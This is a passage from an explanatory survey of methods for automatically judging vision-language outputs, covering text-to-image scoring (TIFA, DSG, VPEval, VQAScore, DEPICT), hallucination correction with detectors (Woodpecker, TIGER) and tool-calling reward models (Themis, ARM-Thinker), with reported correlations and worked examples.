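The breakdown is less certain than CASTER's because Ma and colleagues based it on a language model's verdicts on each attempt, instead of replacing the visual input with correct information. The model's verdict on whether the task had succeeded matched that of the majority of three human experts on 86 of 100 attempts.

They also compared writing Python with making structured tool calls. Writing code raised the success rate by 7.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 6.6 for the largest Qwen 3.5 model, but made little difference for GPT-5.4, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. The better method for a judge would therefore depend on its language model.

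## Scoring generated images with question lists and programs: TIFA, DSG and VPEval

TIFA, DSG and VPEval judge how well an image from a text-to-image model matches the user's prompt, whereas most of the systems described so far answer questions about images.

TIFA, DSG and VPEval check whether a generated image matches its prompt. If the prompt asks for a blue bicycle next to a red car, the judge has to check whether the image shows a bicycle, whether the bicycle is blue, and so on. A language model can write these questions before any image exists, and the same list works for every image generated from that prompt. The same approach could check a candidate answer about a photograph, since the answer is also a text that may or may not match an image.

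The language model does less here than the text judge in the street example. It writes the questions or the code but never reads the replies, which a fixed formula turns into a score.

### TIFA: a quiz based on the prompt

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to pick out the elements of each prompt, such as objects, colours and activities, and to write two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the first question is "Are there three dogs?", and a faithful image should get a "yes". The second is "How many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another language model answers every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards those where its answer differs from GPT-3's. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found fault with only 7.

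A vision model answers the questions from the image. If there are N questions, aᵢ is the expected answer to question i and vᵢ is the vision model's reply, then

score = (1/N) Σ 1[vᵢ = aᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of questions answered as expected.

Hu and colleagues collected human ratings from 1 to 5 for 800 images, which five text-to-image models had made from 160 prompts, a set now called TIFA160. They compared automatic scores with these ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. TIFA reached 0.60 with the vision model mPLUG. CLIPScore, a common measure that compares numerical encodings of the image and the prompt, reached 0.33.

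The experiment also compared questions with a fixed description. BLIP-2 wrote a caption for each image, and four standard formulas measured how closely the caption's wording matched the prompt. The best formula reached a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.56 when BLIP-2 answered TIFA's questions. Both methods used BLIP-2, so the improvement did not come from a stronger vision model. But part of it may have come from better scoring, because a word-matching formula is much cruder than a language model that reads the caption.

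How well TIFA matches human ratings still depends on the vision model that answers the questions. People answered 1,029 of the questions, and mPLUG agreed with them 84.5% of the time. The weakest of the five vision models agreed 76.1% of the time, and with that model TIFA's correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.49.

### DSG: no bicycle, no blue bicycle

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found several problems with question lists like TIFA's. Some questions covered two facts at once, and others repeated each other, which gave one part of the prompt extra weight. Vision models also gave contradictory answers, such as "no" when asked whether an image contained a motorcycle and then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle was blue.

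DSG takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of meaning breaks sentences into simple propositions. A language model splits the prompt into atomic claims about objects, attributes, relations and overall style. It then writes one yes/no question for each claim and records which questions depend on others. For example, "Is the bicycle blue?" depends on "Is there a bicycle?" If the vision model answers "no" to the question about whether there is a bicycle, DSG also counts the colour question as a "no", whatever the vision model's answer to it.

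Experts who checked 30 prompts judged 96.5% of DSG's questions to be atomic, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They judged 97.5% of DSG's questions to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

TIFA and DSG can give the same image different scores. In an invented example, the prompt is "a blue bicycle next to a red car", but the image shows a red car next to a blue bench. The vision model correctly answers that there is no bicycle, but when asked about the bicycle, it gives the bench's colour and position. Under TIFA, the model answers both questions in each row of the table, while under DSG it answers only the first.

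| Element | Questions | Replies | TIFA | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Is there a bicycle? What is next to the car? | No; a bench | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Blue | Is the bicycle blue? What colour is the bicycle? | Yes; blue | 2 of 2 | 0 (no bicycle) |
| Car | Is there a car? What is the red object? | Yes; a car | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Red | Is the car red? What colour is the car? | Yes; red | 2 of 2 | 1 |
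| Next to | Is the bicycle next to the car? Is it next to the car or on top of it? | Yes; next to it | 2 of 2 | 0 (no bicycle) |
| Score | | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The whole difference comes from the dependencies, since DSG's five questions would also score 4/5 = 0.8 without them. Cho and colleagues tested another version that leaves dependent questions out of the total, which would give 2/3, or about 0.67. The human raters for TIFA160 were told to treat a missing object's attributes and relations as missing too, as DSG does.

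The rule can also magnify a mistake. If the image shows the blue bicycle but the vision model misses it, one wrong reply lowers the score from 1 to 0.4. Without the dependencies, the score would fall only to 0.8.

Cho and colleagues tested the rule with PaLI, a vision-language model from Google. Dependencies raised PaLI's agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%, but the correlation with overall ratings barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.571. Some of the gain in agreement probably arose because annotators marked questions about missing objects as invalid instead of answering them. The correlation may have stayed almost the same because it depends only on the order of the images, and an image with a missing object tends to rank low with or without the rule. Dependencies are therefore most useful to someone reading the replies to find out what went wrong.

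With two of three vision models, scores from DSG's questions correlated better with human ratings than scores from TIFA's. The correlations were 0.571 for DSG and 0.431 for TIFA with PaLI, 0.463 and 0.352 with mPLUG, and 0.442 and 0.460 with InstructBLIP. TIFA's 0.352 with mPLUG is far below the 0.60 that Hu and colleagues reported on the same prompts, but Cho and colleagues used different raters, so the two papers' correlations are not directly comparable.

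### When the vision model keeps saying yes

PaLI's answers matched people's on 83.0% of questions about objects and 67.4% of questions about counts, but on only 13.7% of questions about written text. If an image contained any text, PaLI almost always said the wording was right. For the three text-to-image models in this test, people judged between 1.8% and 5.1% of the text to be correct, while PaLI accepted over 70%. This error is systematic, so asking PaLI again would not have helped.

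The expected answer to every DSG question is "yes", so a vision model that says "yes" too often raises every score. The three text-to-image models averaged between 80.5% and 83.9% when PaLI answered the questions, and between 59.1% and 66.2% when people did. Both sets of answers ranked the models in the same order, so a judge with this bias may still be useful for choosing between models, even though it greatly overstates how good their images are.

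Using a dedicated text reader for the questions about wording raised PaLI's agreement with people from 60.3% to 66.8% on prompts that asked for text. Using an object detector for counting lowered agreement slightly, from 66.1% to 64.9%.

### VPEval: a program that calls specialists

*Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023) introduces VPEval, a judge built around specialised vision models. As in ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls these models, but VPEval's program checks an image against its prompt instead of answering a question.

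VPEval has eight modules. Three of them report what is in the image:

- `objDet` finds objects that match a phrase and returns their boxes and depths.
- `ocr` finds and reads any text in the image.
- `vqa` asks BLIP-2 a multiple-choice question.

The other five use these to decide whether the image passes a check:

- `objectEval` checks whether the detector found an object.
- `countEval` compares the number of boxes with a condition such as "==3".
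- `spatialEval` compares boxes or depths to check whether one object is above, below, left of, right of, in front of or behind another. It asks BLIP-2 about any other relation.
- `scaleEval` compares the areas of two boxes to check which object is bigger or whether they are the same size, and asks BLIP-2 about other comparisons.
- `textEval` looks for the required words in the text reader's output.

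GPT-3.5 receives the list of modules and 12 example prompts with their programs, then writes a program for the new prompt. The final score is the average of the checks. Each module also draws boxes around the objects or text it found and fills in a sentence template to explain its result. Like ViperGPT's record of intermediate values, the explanation shows the output that produced the score.

For the bicycle prompt, a program could use `objectEval` to look for the bicycle and the car, and `vqa` to check their colours. `spatialEval` measures only six relations, and "next to" is not one of them, so BLIP-2 would also answer that question. VPEval has no rule like DSG's dependency rule, so if BLIP-2 mistook the bench for the bicycle, the image could still score 0.8.

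Cho, Zala and Bansal first tested VPEval on prompts that each required a single skill. Two experts rated 500 images, and the table shows how closely the automatic scores correlated with their ratings. In the last column, BLIP-2 checks objects, positions and sizes in place of the detector.

| Skill | BLIP-2 alone | VPEval | VPEval with more use of BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.637 | 0.345 | 0.637 |
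| Counts | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| Positions | 0.389 | 0.489 | 0.512 |
| Sizes | 0.261 | 0.294 | 0.295 |
| Written text | 0.313 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Overall | 0.650 | 0.735 | 0.790 |

CLIP scored 0.204 overall, and the best method based on captions scored 0.293. (The paper's text gives VPEval's overall correlation as 0.666, not 0.735.)

The text reader provided by far the largest gain. The detector was about as good as BLIP-2 at counting objects and much worse at deciding whether an object was present. A judge with several perception models needs to use the most reliable one for each kind of claim.

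VPEval's advantage was much smaller on the mixed prompts of TIFA160. It reached 0.569, compared with 0.559 for TIFA using BLIP-2, and the version that made more use of BLIP-2 reached 0.603. TIFA reached 0.597 with mPLUG, so changing its vision model helped almost as much as adding all of VPEval's extra modules. The specialist modules may have added little because few parts of these prompts concerned the layout of objects. In a sample of 20 prompts, only 11 of the 81 elements did.

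Two experts also checked programs for 50 of these prompts. On average, the programs covered 94% of the elements, and the modules gave the right result 83% of the time. GPT-3.5 was therefore good at deciding what to check, and the vision modules made most of the mistakes.

### The case for asking one question

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, object that splitting up a prompt can destroy its meaning. Given "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" The answer to both would still be "yes" for an image that swaps the moods, showing an angry person on the phone and a happy one sitting down.

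Lin and colleagues' alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question).

This makes VQAScore a sighted judge.

Visual programs do especially badly on Winoground, where each test has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. To pass, a method must pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. People succeed 85.5% of the time and guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time, but ViperGPT scored 7.8% and VPEval 6.3%. The programs can score below chance because ties count as failures, and a few yes/no checks often give both captions the same score. Lin and colleagues report that VQAScore scored two to five times as high as measures such as CLIPScore on Winoground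 and a similar benchmark, and that it agreed with human ratings better than TIFA and DSG did.

They give two explanations besides the loss of meaning. DSG records only yes or no, so it treats a 55% "yes" the same as a 95% "yes", while a probability preserves the difference. They also trained their own model so that the question affects how it processes the image, and found that this helped.

### Splitting the prompt without losing so much

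Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, compared the methods using one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, so that differences in the scores come from how each method asks its questions. Soft-TIFA is a newer version of TIFA that averages the probability of "yes" over all the questions. The first three columns of the table give correlations with human ratings, and the last two give accuracy. The task in NegBench is to choose which of four captions fits an image, and many of the captions say something is absent.

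| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT's questions alone | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 65.8% | 88.3% |
| DEPICT with VQAScore's question | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

VQAScore clearly beats DSG throughout, and Soft-TIFA everywhere except TIFA160. TIFA160 may be an exception because Hu and colleagues told its raters to base their scores on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is roughly what a question list checks.

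DSG's low scores are partly due to asking several questions, but much of the problem is how it splits the prompt and records the replies. When Ramos and colleagues kept the questions the same and replaced yes/no replies with probabilities, accuracy on Winoground rose from 48.5% to 64.8%. In a separate test with DEPICT's scoring, writing the questions directly from the prompt instead of from a DSG-style list of claims raised Winoground accuracy from 44.8% to 65.8%.

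DSG and Soft-TIFA also mishandle negation. For the prompt "a street with no cars", a language model might write the question "Are there any cars?" A correct image should get a "no", but both methods always count "yes" as the right answer. This explains why Soft-TIFA scores lower on NegBench than the 25% expected from guessing. A judge checking an answer about a photograph would face the same problem if the answer said that nobody was wearing a helmet.

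DEPICT's solution is to ask each question twice, once about the image and once about the prompt with no image, and then score how well the answers agree. If v and t are the probabilities of "yes" from the image and the prompt, and the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", then

agreement = vt + (1 − v)(1 − t).

For an image of an empty street, v and t might both be 0.05. The agreement is then 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, whereas a method that always treats "yes" as the correct answer would give the image 0.05. DEPICT also gives less weight to questions whose answers aren't clear from the prompt. Its final score is the average of this result and VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt.

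DEPICT uses the same model to answer from the prompt and from the image, so if the same false assumption affects both answers, it counts the two mistakes as agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer.

### Which method leads now

Among methods that need no special training, DEPICT's combined score correlates best with all three sets of human ratings, but its lead over the next-best method is small and is statistically significant only on GenAI-Bench, where it is 0.022. Across eleven vision-language models and five benchmarks, DEPICT matched or beat the strongest alternative in 54 of 55 comparisons, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. These results come from DEPICT's own developers and date from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check them.

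DynEval-4B, a judge trained specifically for this task, still does best on TIFA160. It also splits up the prompt, and it scored 0.802, compared with 0.691 for DEPICT using the same base model. DEPICT did better on GenAI-Bench (0.630 to 0.595) and RichHF (0.607 to 0.546).

A judge that sees the image can also work through a list. In *GenExam* (2025), GPT-5 looked at images made for exam-style prompts and graded them against a list of scoring points. Its scores correlated strongly with five experts' ratings of 250 images, whereas VQAScore did not capture whether the images were correct. GPT-5 is probably much stronger than the model behind VQAScore in that test, so the result doesn't show how much the list contributed.

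Agreement with people also depends on what the judge rates. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a sighted judge's ratings of how well images followed their prompts correlated at 0.70 with human ratings, about as high as the correlation between human raters. The judge was less reliable on visual defects and was too lenient about unreadable text, an error similar to PaLI's.

For text judges, the most useful comparison is between VQAScore and DEPICT's questions alone, because both use the same vision model. The questions score 0.027 lower on GenAI-Bench and 0.044 lower on RichHF, but 0.026 higher on TIFA160. A question list can therefore come close to a judge that sees the image on this task, provided the vision model reports probabilities and not just "yes" or "no". However, the vision model has to answer more questions about each image, an average of about 5.5 on GenAI-Bench compared with one for VQAScore.

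## Checking an answer's statements with a detector: Woodpecker

Woodpecker (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) checks a vision-language model's answer against a photograph, which is much closer to a text judge's task than scoring a generated image. It is designed to correct hallucinations, meaning details that the image doesn't support, after the model has finished writing. Woodpecker rewrites answers rather than grading them, but the first four of its five stages gather evidence that a judge could use.

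### The five stages on the street photograph

The candidate answer was: "The cyclist beside the red car wears a helmet, and three people wait at the crossing." With invented replies, Woodpecker would process it like this:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the answer and lists its main objects: cyclist, car, helmet, person and crossing.
2. A fixed template asks whether each object is in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as "What colour is the car?" and "What is the person doing?"
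3. Grounding DINO answers the questions about existence and number. It is an open-vocabulary detector, so it can look for any object named in words. It finds one cyclist, two cars, one helmet and three pedestrians. BLIP-2 answers the attribute questions.
4. Woodpecker turns the results into statements, such as "There are three people." It records attributes separately for each person: two are standing at the kerb and one is walking away. If the detector had found no helmet, the statement would be "There is no helmet."
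5. GPT-3.5 receives the original answer, the statements and the coordinates of each object. It changes "three people wait" to "two people wait" and leaves the rest alone.

GPT-3.5 never receives the photograph and has to identify the wrong claims before it can change them, so it already acts as a text judge in the last stage. A developer who wants a verdict can stop after the fourth stage and ask a text judge to mark each atomic claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.

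Running the fifth stage and counting every change as an error would work less well. The prompt also lets GPT-3.5 enrich the answer, so some changes don't correct errors. Claims that the evidence doesn't address also stay in the text and look the same as confirmed ones. Some claims will go unaddressed because, in the second stage, GPT-3.5 is instructed to prefer questions that are easy to decide visually and is not required to cover every object.

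The example could also go wrong in the first stage. The prompt asks for general categories and tells GPT-3.5 to merge similar objects, so it might merge "cyclist" into "person". The detector would then count four people, and GPT-3.5 could change "three people" to "four people" because it is told to make numbers match the count. Even a correct count of three pedestrians seems to confirm the answer. Only BLIP-2's replies about each person show the mistake, and GPT-3.5 must itself combine them with the count, whereas a visual program would do this in code.

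### Gains on existence, and the cost in correct answers

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. They used 50 images and 300 questions in each of three settings, and half the questions were about objects not in the image. When those absent objects were chosen at random, Woodpecker raised accuracy from 54.67% to 85.33% for MiniGPT-4, from 62.00% to 86.33% for mPLUG-Owl, from 72.33% to 86.67% for Otter and from 86.00% to 87.67% for LLaVA.

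Woodpecker narrowed the spread of the four models' scores from more than 30 points to no more than 2.4. On questions this simple, Woodpecker mostly replaces the model's answer with the detector's, so the final scores are a fair estimate of how well the same tools would judge claims that an object exists.

The totals hide two opposite effects. The published percentages for mPLUG-Owl work out as follows:

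| What the image contains | "Yes" before Woodpecker | "Yes" after Woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| The object (150 questions) | 142 | 117 |
| No such object (150 questions) | 106 | 8 |

Woodpecker removed 98 false confirmations, but it also made at least 25 of the 142 correct "yes" answers wrong. That is worthwhile for a model that says "yes" to almost everything, but less so for a judge, because most claims in an ordinary answer are true. If 900 of 1,000 claims about existence were true, then at the rates in the table Woodpecker would reject 198 true claims and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

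False confirmations were also more common when the absent object was a usual part of such scenes. In that setting, mPLUG-Owl still answered "yes" for 26 of 150 absent objects after correction.

### Which tool helps with which claim

MME, another benchmark of yes/no questions, has separate sets for existence, count, colour and position, with two questions per image. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. A model that always says "yes" scores 50, and random guessing averages 75. The table gives scores before and after Woodpecker, rounded to whole numbers.

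| Model | Existence | Count | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 195 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 78 → 155 | 53 → 55 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100 → 183 | 62 → 163 | 65 → 122 | 53 → 60 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 102 → 200 | 73 → 132 | 67 → 145 | 58 → 78 |
| Otter | 185 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 118 → 165 | 50 → 52 |

Scores for counts and colours improved a great deal. Scores for position barely changed for three of the four models, and those three stayed below chance. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is poor at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 may not reliably infer them from coordinates.

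The Woodpecker paper measured each tool's contribution by taking an imaginary model that always says "yes" and correcting its answers with evidence from the detector alone, BLIP-2 alone, or both. The detector produced most of the gain on existence and counts, BLIP-2 produced the gain on colour, and using both worked best.

This result follows largely from the design, since Woodpecker never gave BLIP-2 the questions about existence. In VPEval's tests, BLIP-2 was better than the detector at answering such questions, so Woodpecker's use of a detector isn't enough reason to choose one for them.

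Yin and colleagues also used the always-yes model to classify the outcomes of correction. Woodpecker kept a right answer or fixed a wrong one in 79.2% of cases. In the other 20.8%, it missed an error or made a correct answer wrong. They describe the rates of both failures as low, but they calculated each as a share of all questions. Only half the always-yes answers were correct to begin with, so the chance that Woodpecker makes a correct answer wrong is twice the published rate.

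For open descriptions, Woodpecker used GPT-4V to compare the original and corrected answers with the image in view. GPT-4V rated the corrected answers as more accurate for all four models, by 0.3 to 1.5 points out of 10. In one case, the original answer mentioned a single tyre near an elephant, and the detector correctly found two. However, the test used only ten queries, and the corrected answers contained coordinates, which GPT-4V praised as extra detail.

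### What moving the threshold does

Grounding DINO gives each possible object a confidence score, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold. If the threshold is low, the system may accept a bollard as a pedestrian and confirm a false claim. Raising the threshold makes such errors less likely but gives the judge no new information about the image, and the system may then miss a pedestrian who is half hidden behind a car and deny a true claim.

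The numbers in this table are invented. The detector checks 200 claims that an object exists, 160 true and 40 false. The last column applies the same error rates to 100 true and 100 false claims.

| Threshold | False denials | False confirmations | All errors | All errors if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 55 |
| 0.35 | 16 | 10 | 26 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 30 |

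The best threshold is 0.35 when most claims are true and 0.50 when half are. A developer who chose the threshold on a balanced benchmark such as POPE could therefore set it too high for ordinary answers. Yin and colleagues used Grounding DINO's default settings.

Thresholds also affect counts. In the street photograph, a high threshold might remove the pedestrian who is walking away, which would lower the count from three to two. The judge would then correctly reject "three people wait", but because the detector missed a person rather than because one of the three is walking away.

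A judge can avoid some of these errors by using two thresholds for the detector's confidence score. It would confirm objects that score above the higher threshold, reject those that score below the lower one, and send the rest to a different perception model.

### Later tests of Woodpecker

*CutPaste&Find* (2025) introduces a competing checker and reruns Woodpecker with GPT-4o in place of GPT-3.5. Woodpecker's accuracy was 89.67% to 93.33% on POPE, but only 55.00% and 56.67% on two sets of questions from R-Bench, which asks about relations between objects. Guessing would score 50% on R-Bench. The better language model evidently didn't make up for the missing evidence about relations.

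Four examples in *CutPaste&Find* show different kinds of failure:

- Woodpecker denied that a photograph contained a sports ball, although it did.
- It accepted an ordinary table as one "which can be considered a dining table". The detector had found a table, and the language model stretched the result to fit the claim.
- It said a baby was smiling, while the competing system gave the smile a score of only 0.34.
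- It found a woman on a couch but replied that its evidence "does not confirm that the couch is a black leather one".

*CutPaste&Find* counts the couch example as a weakness, but for a judge, that reply is much better than a guess because it shows which attribute needs another question.

The competing system handles missed objects more carefully. When its detector finds nothing, it asks BLIP-2 whether the object is there before deciding. It also uses the probability of "yes" instead of the yes-or-no answer, and compares parts of the image with labelled examples from a large collection of photographs. It scored 79.00% and 72.33% on the two R-Bench sets.

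On 50 images from POPE, it scored 94.67% in the hardest setting and 95.67% with randomly chosen objects. On the full benchmark of 9,000 questions, those scores fell to 81.26% and 86.80%. Woodpecker's POPE results also come from 50 images per setting, so a lead of a few points on samples this small is weak evidence that either system is better.

### When correction adds errors

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* that a model asked to criticise an answer can adopt the answer's mistakes. If the answer mentions an umbrella that isn't in a beach photograph, a critic that reads the answer while looking at the photograph may also conclude that the umbrella is there. They tested this on 1,000 photographs by measuring the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object.

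When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B criticised and revised its own captions, the share rose from 7.0% to 8.0%, about as much as it varies between repeated runs. The captions' measured similarity to human captions fell more clearly, from 0.588 to 0.528. Among newer proprietary models, self-criticism raised the share from 8.0% to 10.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, left it at 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and lowered it from 3.0% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Self-correction can therefore add errors, but it doesn't always.

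Their own system, TIGER, lists three-part facts from the image, such as (cyclist, beside, car), before it considers the answer. It then lists the answer's claims in the same form, compares the two lists, and sends only the riskiest claims back to the vision-language model to recheck against the image. For captions, it sends the riskiest 20% of claims in each round, for up to five rounds. The model may correct a claim, keep it, or remove it if it can't verify it, and it leaves the other claims unchanged.

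Zhao and colleagues also ran a version of Woodpecker on the same photographs:

| Model that wrote the captions | No correction | Woodpecker re-run | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Woodpecker added errors for one model and removed them for three. The one bad result comes from a re-run that differs from the original system in important ways, so it is weak evidence against that system. The re-run uses Grounding DINO with a threshold of 0.35 but no question-answering model, and the model that corrects the caption can see the image. When the detector fails to find an object, the original would write a statement such as "There is no umbrella," but the re-run skips the object and so loses the most direct evidence that it was invented.

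### Scoring each claim separately

TIGER's comparison of the two lists uses only text, so a text judge could borrow it. The risk of a claim f is

r(f) = (1 − s(f)) + λc(f),

where s(f) is how well the facts from the image support the claim, c(f) is how strongly they conflict with it, and λ sets the weight of conflict. Both s and c run from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.5 for captions.

TIGER measures support by comparing the claim with each fact, part by part, and averaging the three similarities. A claim can also gain support from another claim about the same object, at 70% of its value. TIGER measures conflict by multiplying the average similarity of the first two parts by the difference between the third parts, so conflict is highest when only the third parts differ.

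Suppose the claim is (cyclist, wearing, helmet), and the answer also claims (cyclist, beside, car), which the image supports exactly. Suppose also that identical words have a similarity of 1 and different words have a similarity of 0.

| What the list from the image says about headgear | Support | Conflict | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist wears a helmet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
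| The cyclist wears a cap | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The order is sensible, and a judge could read the three levels as confirmed, undecided and contradicted. But even the confirmed claim has a conflict of 0.5, because the formula treats "beside a car" as partly contradicting "wearing a helmet". The scores are therefore better for choosing what to check next than for giving a verdict.

Splitting can also lose part of a claim's meaning, as Lin and colleagues objected. For example, "Three people wait at the crossing" becomes (people, count, 3) and (people, waiting at, crossing). If the image shows three people but only two are waiting, both parts can look correct even though the claim is false.

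How much TIGER gains from reading the image independently varies by model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.5% of captions mentioned an object absent from the image after self-criticism. Using separate lists without risk scores lowered this to 5.1%, and adding the scores lowered it only slightly more, to 5.0%. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the separate lists brought the share back to the uncorrected 7.0%, and adding the scores lowered it to 5.0%.

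TIGER makes a fixed list from the image, so the answer can't bias the list, but the list can leave things out. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 30% of it, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose only from 5.0% to 5.4%, probably because the model could look at the image again while revising, which a text judge can't do. Woodpecker's detector is a compromise, since it receives the name of an object to look for but not the sentence that claims the object is there.

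### What remains hard for detectors

Relations are difficult to check because finding two objects doesn't establish how they relate. A detector can find the cyclist and both red cars without showing which car the cyclist is beside. Comparing the objects' coordinates helps with "left of" or "above", but not with "holding" or "looking at".

Actions raise a similar problem. A person waiting to cross and a person waiting for a friend may look the same inside a bounding box. *CutPaste&Find* reports that its system found two women and recognised table tennis, but couldn't tell whether the women were playing against each other.

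Claims that something is absent are even harder to check. When the detector finds nothing, the object may be absent or the detector may have missed it, the same ambiguity as in ViperGPT's programs. If an answer says there are no dogs in the picture and the detector misses a dog, the check confirms a false claim. Raising the detector's threshold makes this error more common, whereas it reduces false confirmations of claims that something exists. The competing system in *CutPaste&Find* also failed on a question about trees without lights, because it found the trees but didn't separate those with lights from those without.

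Grounding DINO can find a sign but doesn't read it, and Woodpecker has no text reader, so BLIP-2 answers any questions about the wording. Adding a text reader, as VPEval does, would supply the words, but not always their context. If the text reader returns "OPEN", the judge still has to determine whether the sign belongs to the bakery or to the shop next door.

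## Reward models trained to call visual tools: ARM-Thinker and an adaptive verifier

Woodpecker's developers decided in advance which tool would check which kind of claim. Other groups have trained the judge to decide which tools to call and when. Most of these judges also receive the image, so their results show whether requesting evidence on demand helps, but not how well a judge would do if the tools were its only source of information about the image.

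### Themis: a text reward model that looks things up

Reward models that call tools began with text. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model that can call seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a weather service and Google, before it scores an answer. An ordinary reward model outputs a score immediately, relying on what it learned in training. Themis first writes about whether it needs a tool, then calls the tool, reads the result and writes a rationale before it outputs a score.

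Like other reward models, Themis learns from pairs of answers. If r is its score, x the question, y₁ the better answer and y₂ the worse one, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3 for the better answer reduces it to 0.05. A further loss teaches Themis to reproduce example tool calls, which GPT-4 had planned and people had carried out.

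The table compares Themis with a reward model built on the same language model, Vicuna-7B, and trained on the same pairs without tools.

| Tool the question was written for | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.67% | 90.91% |
| Weather | 83.54% | 100% |
| Calendar | 83.96% | 100% |
| Calculator | 94.16% | 98.05% |
| Wiki | 92.61% | 93.31% |
| Google | 72.39% | 64.92% |
| All questions, including code and multiple tools | 75.63% | 93.31% |

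Tools helped most when their output nearly settled the question, as a weather record does. With Google, Themis did worse than the model without tools. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixed sources of their training data, particularly Reddit. Another possible reason is that search results need more interpretation. If so, a text judge would find a detector's count easier to use than a long description.

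The gain was less convincing on unfamiliar data. Themis scored 55.0% on 150 pairs from another dataset, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. After both models had trained on 500 examples from that dataset, Themis scored 70.0% and the model without tools scored 65.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis based its scores on what the tools returned. They took cases it had judged correctly and altered the tool's output so that the original right answer became wrong, for example by changing New York's weather from sunny to raining. Accuracy measured against the altered facts fell only slightly, so Themis was following the tool. A text-only judge also has to rely on the vision model's replies, but then an error in a reply would carry over into its verdict.

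### Having the image is not enough

Themis needed a tool to get the weather in New York. A judge with vision already has the image, so the benefit of a tool call is less obvious. The call may help by making the judge examine the image.

Zou and colleagues measured how strongly their judges, which made little use of the image, favoured the more informative answer. They define this informativeness bias as

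bias = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative.

A judge unaffected by informativeness would have a bias near zero. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o had a bias of 59.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6. GPT-4o chose correctly in about 85.3% of pairs where the better answer was more informative, and in 26.3% of the other pairs.

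Length explains part of the bias, since informative answers tend to be longer. But when Zou and colleagues made the answers equal in length, the bias was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini.

The image did matter more when the less informative answer was correct, so these judges can use it to some extent. A judge that has to fetch a specific fact before giving its verdict might pay more attention to the image. The experiments on tool-calling judges below can't confirm this because they don't measure informativeness bias.

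### How ARM-Thinker judges an answer

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to call tools while judging answers. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then either makes one tool call or gives its verdict. The result of a call is added to the model's input for the next turn.

ARM-Thinker has 22 tools:

- One crops and enlarges part of an image. The model gives the corners of a box on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and receives that region as a new image.
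- Two fetch pages from a long document, either by page number or by a search that returns up to five pages joined side by side.
- Nineteen check the text of an answer, for instance whether its word count is within a range or whether it contains a required keyword. They return "True" or "False".

A text judge could use the 19 text checks unchanged. The other three tools return images, so the judge would need a perception model to read the crop or the page.

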